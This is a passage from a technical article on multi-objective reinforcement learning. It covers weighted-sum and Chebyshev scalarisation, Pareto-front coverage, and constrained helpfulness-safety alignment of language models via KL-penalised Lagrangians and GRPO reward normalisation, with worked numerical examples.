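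Their proof shows that unless a policy is optimal for some weights, small changes to it in several states can move its value vector in any direction. A sequence of such changes can follow a straight line from one policy's values to another's. They also give the shorter proof using occupancy measures, whose convexity they trace to Kallenberg's 1983 work on constrained problems. Their contribution was to apply this known result to a mistaken claim about weighted sums.

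The result assumes a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution over starting states. One could instead look for policies that no other policy improves on from all starting states at once. In a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, Lu, Herman and Yu consider the policy of tossing a fair coin in both states. No other policy improves on it from both starting states, but from one of them, another policy is better on both objectives, so maximizing a weighted sum of the values from that state would never select the coin-tossing policy. The discrepancy disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, provided that the process can get from any state to any other.

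Lu, Herman and Yu argue that algorithms using weighted sums find so few points because the algorithms are biased toward deterministic policies and almost every set of weights selects a corner of the polytope. Selecting a whole face requires exact weights, so a tiny numerical error is enough to miss it. Even with the right weights, all points on the face have the same weighted sum.

Their remedy is to add a bonus $\alpha f(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$ to every reward, where $f$ is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities. One such function is entropy, which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices. In the one-step example, with weights that sum to 1 and entropy as the bonus, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ this gives:

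| Weight on the first reward | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | (0.03, 9.96) |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | (0.10, 9.87) |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 4.7% | 93.6% | (0.36, 9.55) |
| 0.4 | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | (1.49, 8.30) |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 15.5% | 42.2% | (4.84, 4.84) |

Each weight now has a single optimal policy, which changes gradually as the weight changes. But the policy sometimes takes B, so equal weights give $(4.84, 4.84)$ instead of $(5,5)$. A smaller bonus reduces the rewards less but makes the policy more sensitive to the weight. At $\alpha = 0.1$, equal weights give almost exactly $(5,5)$, but lowering $w$ from 0.50 to 0.49 cuts the probability of A from 50% to 12%. At $\alpha = 10$, even putting all the weight on the first reward gives only about $(6.4, 3.1)$.

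Lu, Herman and Yu built an algorithm on this idea, CAPQL, which trains one network for all weights, and tested it on four simulated walking and running tasks. CAPQL had a higher average return over randomly drawn weights than two earlier weighted-sum methods, and its results varied less between training runs than those of the continuous-action version of one of them. On one task they also varied the strength of the bonus, and performance fell at the largest value, 0.8. The results are good evidence that the bonus stabilises training, but weaker evidence about whether the method covers a whole front, because all the weights drawn were within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting.

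### The claim about "non-convex regions"

Many papers still say that weighted sums miss part of the front. For instance, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) calls linear methods "theoretically incapable of recovering solutions within non-convex regions of the Pareto front". This is correct for finite sets of options, but the front of expected values in an MDP has no such regions when the policy may randomise freely.

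Experiments that seem to confirm the claim tend to use deterministic policies. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and then takes the best one. The weighted-sum version had trouble finding solutions in the dents of the front, while Pareto Q-learning, which keeps sets of undominated value vectors, found most of them. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes resource-allocation problems deliberately designed with dented fronts, and it scores each trained policy by running it deterministically. The usual warning is right in settings like these, where B is a real option that a weighted sum cannot find.

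Language models are a harder case, but a non-convex mapping from a model's parameters to its objectives does not by itself make the front non-convex. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weights "provably" fail on non-convex fronts, and argues that the problem is especially serious for language models because this mapping is highly non-convex. Suppose, however, that a single parameter $\eta$ sets the probability of A to $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and the policy otherwise takes C. The expected rewards are a non-convex function of $\eta$, yet the achievable vectors still form the straight segment between A and C (without its endpoints).

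A language model samples each token and conditions on all the text so far, so if it could represent every policy, its achievable expected rewards would form a convex set. Real networks cannot represent every policy, so a particular network's front could have dents, as in the example with the forgetful two-step policy. Training could also stop at a local optimum. The hyperplane argument that Lu, Wang and colleagues give shows what would follow if the front had such dents, but it doesn't establish that they exist. In their experiments, changing the weights during training generally beat keeping them fixed. They suggest a possible explanation that doesn't depend on dents, which is that some objectives are easier to learn and stop improving early, while fixed weights keep directing training effort toward them.

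Training can also miss trade-offs for reasons other than the shape of the front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard claim about convex regions but attributes much of the poor coverage to optimisation. In its experiments, the gradients of different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps. Adding the weighted advantages together at the start of each update cancelled 60 to 65 percent of their total size.

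Their method uses PPO, a common training algorithm that clips each update to stop the policy from moving too far at once. The method clips each objective's update separately, then weights and adds the results. It found broader fronts than earlier methods while still using linear weights. This isn't quite a clean test of weighted sums, because clipping is non-linear and the method also rewards the policy for behaving differently under different preferences. Still, if adding the updates after clipping can recover missing trade-offs, their absence didn't prove that the front was non-convex.

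### Why even weights give uneven solutions

Mapping the front with evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, generally doesn't produce evenly spaced solutions, even when the front is convex and the solver is perfect. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) drew attention to this problem.

A weight determines the slope of the front at the solution, not the solution's position. On a smooth front with two objectives, that slope is $-w/(1-w)$. Where the front is nearly straight, the slope hardly changes, so a small change in weight moves the solution a long way, while a large change in weight hardly moves it where the front bends sharply. A polytope is the extreme case, since each corner is optimal for a range of weights, while all the points on an edge are optimal together for only one. If B earned $(6,6)$, the eleven weights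 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would return three distinct points, apart from ties.

Adding an entropy bonus smooths the problem and removes the jumps, but equal changes in the weight can still move the expected rewards by very different amounts. In the table above, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 moves them a distance of about 0.11, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 moves them about 4.8.

A year later, Das and Dennis published an alternative, normal-boundary intersection, and proved that it gives evenly distributed points. It spaces starting points evenly on the line or plane between the single-objective optima, then moves from each at right angles to that line or plane, as far as possible towards the front. This replaces each weighted sum with a constrained problem. De Weck and Willcox add in their lecture notes that if the boundary is concave enough, some of the points the method finds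 may not be Pareto optimal and have to be filtered out afterwards.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, keep the weighted sum and change the spacing of the weights. Let $f(w)$ be the point on the front that weight $w$ returns. They define

$$v(w) = \left\lVert \frac{d f(w)}{dw} \right\rVert, \qquad s(w) = \int_0^w v(q)\,dq, \qquad \Phi(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(1)},$$

so that $v$ is the speed at which the solution moves along the front, $s$ is the distance covered, and $\Phi$ is the share of the front covered by weight $w$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced points, they use the weights $\Phi^{-1}(n/N)$ for $n = 0,\dots,N$.

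For a one-state problem with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the speed has an explicit formula, which amounts to

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\operatorname{Var}(r_1 - r_2),$$

where the variance is over the actions of the best policy for $w$. A policy that nearly always takes the same action has a small variance, so changing the weight has little effect on it. That is why the solutions bunch up near C in the table.

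In larger problems $\Phi$ is unknown, and SURF estimates it in rounds. It starts with evenly spaced weights, partly solves the weighted problem for each, and measures the distances between neighbouring value vectors. It uses these distances to update its estimate of $\Phi$, chooses new weights, and continues training each policy from where it stopped. Jiang, Huang and Chen prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks geometrically to a floor of order $1/N^2$. The proof covers two objectives and requires the weighted problem to have a unique solution that moves smoothly with the weight. An MDP with a KL penalty meets these conditions if the policies keep visiting every state and the two rewards conflict, but an ordinary finite MDP does not, because its front has corners and flat edges.

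One of their two measures of evenness is the gap ratio, the longest distance between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so perfectly even spacing gives a ratio of 1. They also report hypervolume, the size of the region that the solutions dominate above a reference point. Hypervolume units differ between tasks.

| Task | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURF |
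|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (treasure against travel time) | 17.16 | 1.45 | 1.83 | 3.87 |
| Fishwood (fish against wood) | 1.75 | 1.12 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| Mountain car (speed against effort) | 74.96 | 3.75 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Reddit summaries (quality against faithfulness) | 5.89 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 4.03 |

The improvement is clearest on Deep Sea Treasure, while evenly spaced weights were already adequate on Fishwood. The Reddit result, from a language model with half a billion parameters, is uncertain because SURF's gap ratio had a standard deviation of 5.35 across ten small batches. Evenly spaced solutions also aren't necessarily good ones. On Deep Sea Treasure, a method that averages the parameters of separately trained models had a nearly perfect gap ratio of 1.04, but its solutions were not on the front.

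### The utility of averages and the average utility

Some preferences are not weighted sums. For example, a decision-maker who cares only about the lower of the two rewards has utility $u(v_1,v_2) = \min(v_1,v_2)$. How good is the coin toss between A and C under this utility?

The coin toss has expected rewards $(5,5)$, with utility 5. But each toss gives either $(10,0)$ or $(0,10)$, and both have utility 0, so the average utility is 0. B has utility 4 under both calculations. The coin toss is the best policy if utility applies to expected rewards, and B is best if utility applies to each outcome.

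The surveys by Roijers and colleagues and by Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria. The scalarised expected return (SER), $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, applies the utility function $u$ to the expected value of $R$, the vector of total rewards from one run. The expected scalarised return (ESR), $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$, is the average utility over runs. The two are equal when $u$ is linear, so the distinction doesn't matter for weighted sums. When $u$ is concave, as the minimum is, ESR cannot exceed SER.

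*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) suggests that SER makes sense for repeated decisions, while ESR matters when each run has to turn out well. A charity that alternates between two towns over many years can look at its averages. A patient who will be treated only once can't receive the average of a cure with terrible side effects and a harmless pill that does nothing.

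Under SER with an increasing utility, free mixing guarantees that some optimum lies on the convex front, so it maximizes a weighted sum for some choice of weights. When the utility is the minimum of the objectives, those weights are equal, and A, C and all their mixtures tie. Under ESR, B is the best choice, but no weights select it.

ESR can also require memory. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a taxi has three time steps left and two neighbourhoods to serve. Each ride takes one step and earns 1 for its neighbourhood. Driving between neighbourhoods also takes one step but earns nothing. Starting in the first neighbourhood, the taxi can earn $(3,0)$, $(1,1)$ or $(0,2)$. No weighted sum selects $(1,1)$, but a utility that multiplies the two totals does. To earn $(1,1)$, the taxi has to take two different actions in the same place, first giving a ride and then driving to the other neighbourhood.

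A memoryless deterministic policy can't do both. A memoryless policy that gives a ride there with probability $p$ earns $(1,1)$ with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most one quarter.

A policy that depends on the time remaining would be enough for the taxi, but in general the policy must also depend on the rewards earned so far. Suppose the agent can add either $(1,1)$ or $(10,0)$ to its total, and the utility is again the product. On their own, the two options have utilities 1 and 0, so the first is better. If the agent has already earned $(0,10)$, the totals are $(1,11)$ and $(10,10)$, with utilities 11 and 100, so the second is better.

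Peng and colleagues therefore define the optimal value in terms of the state $s$, the rewards so far $R$, and the number of steps left $t$:

$$V^*(s,R,t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V^*\big(s',\, R + \gamma^{T-t} r(s,a),\, t-1\big), \qquad V^*(s,R,0) = u(R),$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $r(s,a)$ is a vector. This is ordinary dynamic programming on a larger set of states. Because there may be very many possible values of $R$, their algorithm rounds them down to a grid. They prove that for smooth utilities and a fixed number of objectives, it gets close to the optimum in time that grows polynomially with the number of states.

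### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization (many papers spell it Tchebycheff) measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point $z$, usually the best achievable value of each objective taken separately. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i^\pi).$$

In the three-action example the ideal point is $(10,10)$. A falls short by $(0,10)$, B by $(6,6)$ and C by $(10,0)$. With equal weights, B wins because its largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for A and C. B wins for any weight on the first objective between 0.375 and 0.625.

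If the decision-maker may mix policies and the Chebyshev formula applies to expected values, equal weights select $(5,5)$, with a largest shortfall of 5. The formula therefore also helps where a weighted sum finds the right face but gives all its points the same score. On the segment from A to C, weight $w$ selects the single point $(10w, 10(1-w))$, so evenly spaced weights give evenly spaced points on this front. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the formula for a similar reason. It shows that the value vectors of policies that satisfy a set of safety constraints form a convex polytope, and that the smoothed formula can cover the whole safe front and follow a stated preference.

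The Chebyshev formula also has drawbacks. The largest shortfall is not a sum of per-step rewards, so the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, and the designer has to choose between SER and ESR. Finding the ideal point means solving a separate problem for each objective, and an error there can change the answer. If the designer wrongly believed that the first objective could reach 20, the largest shortfalls with equal weights would be in the ratio 10 to 16 to 20, and the formula would select A. The formula can also tie a point with one that dominates it. With the correct ideal point, for example, $(4,4)$ and $(4,5)$ both have a largest shortfall of 6. Although every Pareto point is optimal for some Chebyshev weights, *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes that those weights are unknown in advance.

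Training is also harder because only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the maximum, so a small change in the policy can abruptly switch the gradient from one objective to another. Murillo-González and colleagues report that fixed Chebyshev formulas often produce highly variable gradients and unstable training. Their method smooths the maximum more when the objectives' gradients conflict and less when they agree. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* reports that the Chebyshev version found several solutions that the weighted sum had missed, but did not recover the whole front with eleven sets of weights.

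## Language-model training: when a fixed weighted sum is enough

Developers of language models usually add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Like the entropy bonus in CAPQL, the penalty gives each weighted sum a single best policy. In theory, maximising the combined reward with the right multiplier therefore returns the constrained optimum. How well this works in practice depends on the strength of the penalty and how closely training follows the theory.

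### Two rewards and a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reference model, which is a language model that has already learned from examples how to answer prompts. The reference model is a randomised policy that, given a prompt $x$, produces each response $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. If we treat the whole response as one action, the problem has a single step, and the prompts are its states.

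Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict the comparisons. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to maximise the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence,

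$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

Annotators can also judge helpfulness and safety separately, which gives a helpfulness reward $r_0$ and a safety reward $r_1$. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_0] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_1] \ge \theta_1.$$

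Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF for this problem in 2023. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the method in two steps. It first trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then uses PPO to maximise helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, while adjusting $\lambda$ during training.

Also in 2023, Moskovitz, working with different co-authors than on *ReLOAD*, used constraints to address over-optimisation. A reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want, so training too hard on its score can make responses worse. According to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, they set a threshold for each component of a composite reward and used Lagrange multipliers to adjust the components' weights during training.

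Both methods train the policy and the multipliers together, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Several groups have since tried to avoid this joint training by exploiting the KL penalty.

### The best policy for fixed weights

Fix $\lambda$ and write $S_\lambda = r_0 + \lambda r_1$ for the combined reward. The best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

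where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but tilts them towards responses with a higher combined reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores higher by $0.69\beta$, the best policy produces it twice as often.

To check that nothing does better, take logarithms in this formula and substitute for $S_\lambda$. For each prompt,

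$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S_\lambda] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only maximiser.

The argument behind the fallacy is now valid. If some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, there is a saddle point, and the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. Only one policy does that, so solving the weighted problem must return it. The multipliers need not be unique. If two safety rewards were identical, any split of their combined weight would give the same policy.

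Szepesvári's result still holds, because the penalised problem isn't an ordinary MDP. The KL penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, not just on the state and action, so the best policy is randomised. The objective has also changed, so solving the weighted problem gives the policy that best balances helpfulness and closeness to the reference model, which is generally not the most helpful policy that satisfies the constraint.

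### Small penalties

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, each with probability $\tfrac12$ under the reference model. The cautious response has a helpfulness reward of $-1$ and a safety reward of 1, and the direct response has a reward of 0 for both. If $x$ is the probability of the cautious response and the safety threshold is 0.6, the problem is to maximise $-x$, minus the KL penalty, subject to $x \ge 0.6$.

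The combined reward is $\lambda - 1$ for the cautious response and 0 for the direct one, so the formula for the best policy gives

$$x(\lambda) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lambda-1}{\beta}\right), \qquad \lambda^* = 1 + \beta\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 1 + 0.405\,\beta.$$

At $\lambda^*$ the policy gives the cautious response with probability exactly 0.6, whatever the value of $\beta$. But $\beta$ makes a large difference if the multiplier is slightly off:

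| $\beta$ | $\lambda^*$ | $x$ if $\lambda$ is 0.01 too low | $x$ if $\lambda$ is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.203 | 0.595 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 | 1.041 | 0.576 | 0.624 |
| 0.01 | 1.004 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.0004 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, an error of 0.01 hardly matters. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same error makes the model either violate the constraint badly or act much more cautiously than necessary. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\lambda^*$ goes to 1, where all values of $x$ tie and the weighted sum can no longer pick out the right one.

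Expected safety increases with the multiplier at a rate equal to the variance of the safety reward under $\pi_\lambda$, averaged over prompts, divided by $\beta$. In the example this rate is $x(1-x)/\beta$, or $0.24/\beta$ at the optimum. Whether a given $\beta$ is small therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If both rewards were 100 times larger, $\beta = 1$ would give the same results as $\beta = 0.01$ does here.

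A large $\beta$ makes the multiplier easier to get right but also limits how far the model can move towards better responses. Du and colleagues criticize a 2024 method by Wachi and colleagues for assuming that the multiplier is already known. The method's performance guarantee includes a term for the difference between the multiplier used and the optimal one, and this term can be arbitrarily large.

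### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found a way to compute the multiplier without training the language model at all. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ into the Lagrangian gives the dual function, the highest value that any policy can achieve for a given $\lambda$:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y) + \lambda\,(r_1(x,y)-\theta_1)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

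The reference model is the only model in this formula, so one can sample responses from it, score them once, and search for the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises $D$. $D$ is convex, and its slope at $\lambda$ is the safety margin $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_1] - \theta_1$. If the minimising $\lambda$ is positive, the margin there is zero, so the constraint holds with equality. The search has one variable per constraint and can reuse the same scored responses for different thresholds and values of $\beta$.

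After that, the language model needs only one round of training, with the fixed reward $r_0 + \lambda^* r_1$. Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons between responses. To create these comparisons, they draw pairs of responses, score them with the combined reward, and sample each pair's winner from the Bradley-Terry model.

They also measure safety relative to the reference model, so $\theta_1$ is the reference model's average safety score plus a chosen margin. This suits rewards learned from comparisons, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any comparison for that prompt. An absolute safety score therefore has no clear meaning, but a gain over the reference model does.

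A second version of the method works without separate reward models. The formula for the best policy can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x).$$

We can thus recover the differences in helpfulness between responses to the same prompt from a model $\pi_r$ trained only for helpfulness, and likewise for safety. This version trains one model for each and combines their log-probabilities. Du and colleagues use the same idea in a method that trains two models where Safe RLHF trains three. They first train a model on helpfulness comparisons, then use its probabilities in place of a helpfulness score while training a second model on safety comparisons. Unlike the one-shot method, theirs updates the multiplier between rounds of training.

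In their experiments, Huang and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used prompts from a dataset of about 30,000 expert comparisons and scored responses with the helpfulness and harm models released with Safe RLHF. To compute the multipliers, they drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained a model for each of eight safety margins, from 1.4 points below the reference model's score to 5.4 points above it.

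The trained models' safety gains were close to those predicted, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. Larger multipliers gave safer but less helpful models. In GPT-4 Turbo's evaluation of the responses, the one-shot models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than models from the other methods compared, including single-goal DPO and Safe RLHF. The version without reward models did slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccuracies in the models used as proxies for the rewards.

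The accurate predictions are encouraging, but the same models scored the responses for prediction, training and constraint testing. The result therefore shows that training came close to the target those models defined. The GPT-4 Turbo comparison is better evidence of whether that target corresponds to real safety.

The number of responses per prompt affected the estimated multiplier more than the number of prompts did. The estimate settled at around 600 prompts, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt it tended to be too high, especially for large margins. The extreme case of one sampled response per prompt suggests why. Reweighting the samples then cannot raise average safety, so the estimated $D$ keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows and the search never ends. With a few responses per prompt the search ends, but the samples may still miss safe responses that the model could produce.

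### Where the guarantee breaks down

The derivation assumes that the language model can represent $\pi_\lambda$ exactly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that in real training, a network with a limited set of parameters may be unable to match the ideal probabilities.

Adding a second prompt to the earlier example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and the cautious response to the second has a helpfulness reward of $-3$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.4 for the average probability of the cautious response, the dual calculation gives $\lambda^* \approx 1.55$. The ideal policy gives the cautious response with probability 0.75 on the first prompt, where it reduces helpfulness only a little, and 0.05 on the second.

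If the network cannot tell the prompts apart, its best policy with this multiplier uses the cautious response with probability 0.29 on both, which violates the constraint. It needs a multiplier of about 1.80 to satisfy the constraint. With a threshold of 0.6, the network instead uses the cautious response with probability 0.71 and is safer than necessary.

Ties can return when a network is limited in what it can produce. In the one-prompt example, suppose a network could only produce $x = 0.1$ or $x = 0.9$. Both are equally far from the reference model, so they tie at $\lambda = 1$, and no multiplier makes the network produce 0.6.

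*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) extends the one-shot method to deal with this problem. The multiplier that is optimal when any policy is possible may not produce the best model a particular network can represent, so the method alternates between training the network for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. The paper bounds the remaining error in terms of how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. The disadvantage, as Li and colleagues note, is the computation needed to train the model nearly to completion each time the multiplier changes. Their alternative uses "optimistic" updates, which need less computation and include a prediction of the next gradient.

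Training may not reach the ideal policy even if the network can represent it. By the identity used to prove uniqueness, the Lagrangian of a policy $\pi$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$ below its maximum. In the one-prompt example with the correct multiplier and $\beta = 0.01$, a policy with $x = 0.3$ falls short by only 0.002, although it gives the cautious response half as often as the constraint requires. At $\beta = 0.5$ the shortfall is 0.09, which is much easier to detect during training. A small penalty therefore makes the ideal policy hard to reach and the multiplier hard to get right.

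The rewards are also estimates. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the reward models cause proportionally small losses in the objective and small violations of the constraints. But they measure those errors on responses from the reference model, and a trained model may often produce responses that the reference model rarely produces.

Their proof also assumes that the truly optimal policy satisfies the constraints when scored by the estimated safety models. Du and colleagues describe this kind of assumption as hard to verify. It is also easy to violate, because when the constraint binds, the optimal policy only just meets the threshold, so any underestimate of its safety puts its estimated score below the threshold.

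### Normalising the rewards

GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, adds another complication. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, one can either normalise their weighted sum or normalise each reward first and then take the weighted sum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that the choice matters, especially when the weights are multipliers that change during training.

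For example, we might score a group of four responses with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety. The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the safety scores, which are either 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | −1.41 | −1.0 |
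| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.16 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

Adding before normalising ranks response 3, which is safe but less helpful, above response 2, which is unsafe but more helpful. Normalising first reverses the order.

The paper explains the difference in terms of effective weights. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ in the group and $\sigma_S$ is that of the weighted sum, adding the rewards before normalising gives the normalised reward $i$ a weight of $\lambda_i\sigma_i/\sigma_S$. Here the designer chose weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, but the effective weights are 0.62 and 0.78. They also change from group to group. If only one response in a group of 16 were unsafe, the standard deviation of safety would fall to 0.24, and the effective weights would be 0.86 and 0.52, assuming that the two rewards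 are uncorrelated. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, which changes the effective weight of every other reward. Normalising first fixes the weights on the normalised rewards at 0.8 and 0.2.

When the rewards are added first, dividing by $\sigma_S$ leaves the ratio of the weights on the original rewards at 4 to 1 within a group, so the update still points in the direction of the Lagrangian's gradient. Normalising first changes this ratio, and the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. If each reward had the same standard deviation for every prompt, normalising first would only rescale the multipliers, and a method that learns its multipliers could correct for it. Because the standard deviations differ between prompts, the method may settle on a policy that meets the thresholds but is not optimal for the original problem. The practical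 argument for normalising first is that it makes the multipliers' effect on training more predictable.

The experiments support the practical argument. In a version of the paper's lava gridworld with learned multipliers, the agent has to keep the rates of stepping on lava and running low on battery to 1 percent each. When adding came before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let the rates rise towards the 1 percent limit, which gave the agent more freedom to reach the goal, and the results varied less between runs.

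In a simulated driving task, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters had to plan routes while avoiding collisions, staying on drivable road and driving in the correct direction. Before reinforcement learning, its overall score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.651 on real scenes and 0.444 on synthetic ones.

| Weights | Real scenes, adding first | Real scenes, normalising first | Synthetic scenes, adding first | Synthetic scenes, normalising first |
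|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and fixed | 0.445 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| Tuned and fixed | 0.463 | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.385 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

Normalising first helped in every row, but learning the multipliers helped more. Training with any of the fixed weights left the model worse than before. A version of PPO with learned multipliers scored 0.737 on real scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones, so GRPO was not clearly better overall. None of these methods met every constraint on the test scenes. The target was 99 percent compliance, but GRPO with normalisation first and learned multipliers kept to drivable road in only 92.8 percent of real scenes.

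The paper also reports experiments with language models trained on grade-school mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. With the 7-billion-parameter model, adding first gave 73.1 percent correct answers and an average length of 120 tokens. Normalising first raised these figures to 88.7 percent and 257 tokens. It also improved accuracy in the smaller models, by 7 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and 5 at 3 billion.

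GDPO normalises first but doesn't learn multipliers, so a comparison with it at 7 billion parameters helps to separate the two effects. GDPO averaged 127 tokens and 76.8 percent correct. Normalising first was therefore not enough to protect correctness there, and it worked much better together with an explicit constraint.

### Changing the weights without thresholds

Constrained methods raise or lower a weight depending on whether the policy meets a threshold, but some methods change the weights without a threshold. In their 2025 work on dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues propose two such methods, partly because they believe that fixed weights miss non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

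The first method is for users who have already chosen weights. After each training step, it measures how much the latest version of the model adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies the combined reward in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 when the new version adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. The second method, for users without chosen weights, uses the gradients of the objectives to shift weight towards those whose improvement contributes most to overall performance.

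Despite its name, the first method keeps the weights in the same proportion, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This doesn't change which policy maximises the weighted sum, although with a KL penalty of fixed strength it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that number. The method can therefore change only how training proceeds, and cannot reach any part of the front that fixed weights miss in principle.

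Lu and colleagues tested the first method on mathematics problems with a language model of 8 billion parameters. They trained it for three objectives (accuracy, short answers and clear reasoning), using three sets of weights with each of three training algorithms. Compared with using the same weights without the extra factor, the method did better on all three objectives in four of the nine settings and gave mixed results in the other five. Accuracy improved in seven settings, and length and clarity each improved in six. These comparisons use averages over the best versions of the model found in each run, and Lu and colleagues caution that a better average does not guarantee a better front.

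One of the three algorithms was GRPO, where the factor should make almost no difference. It multiplies all the rewards in a group equally, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. With the weights that favoured accuracy, GRPO's accuracy nevertheless rose from 83.2 to 85.0 percent, and the average answer shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. Unless the implementation left out that division, differences of this size may be ordinary variation between training runs. The changes for the other two algorithms are mostly of similar size, so they are weak evidence for the method. Lu and colleagues report that the second method produced better fronts than three sets of fixed weights did with GRPO. The cancellation doesn't affect that result, because the second method changes the relative weights.

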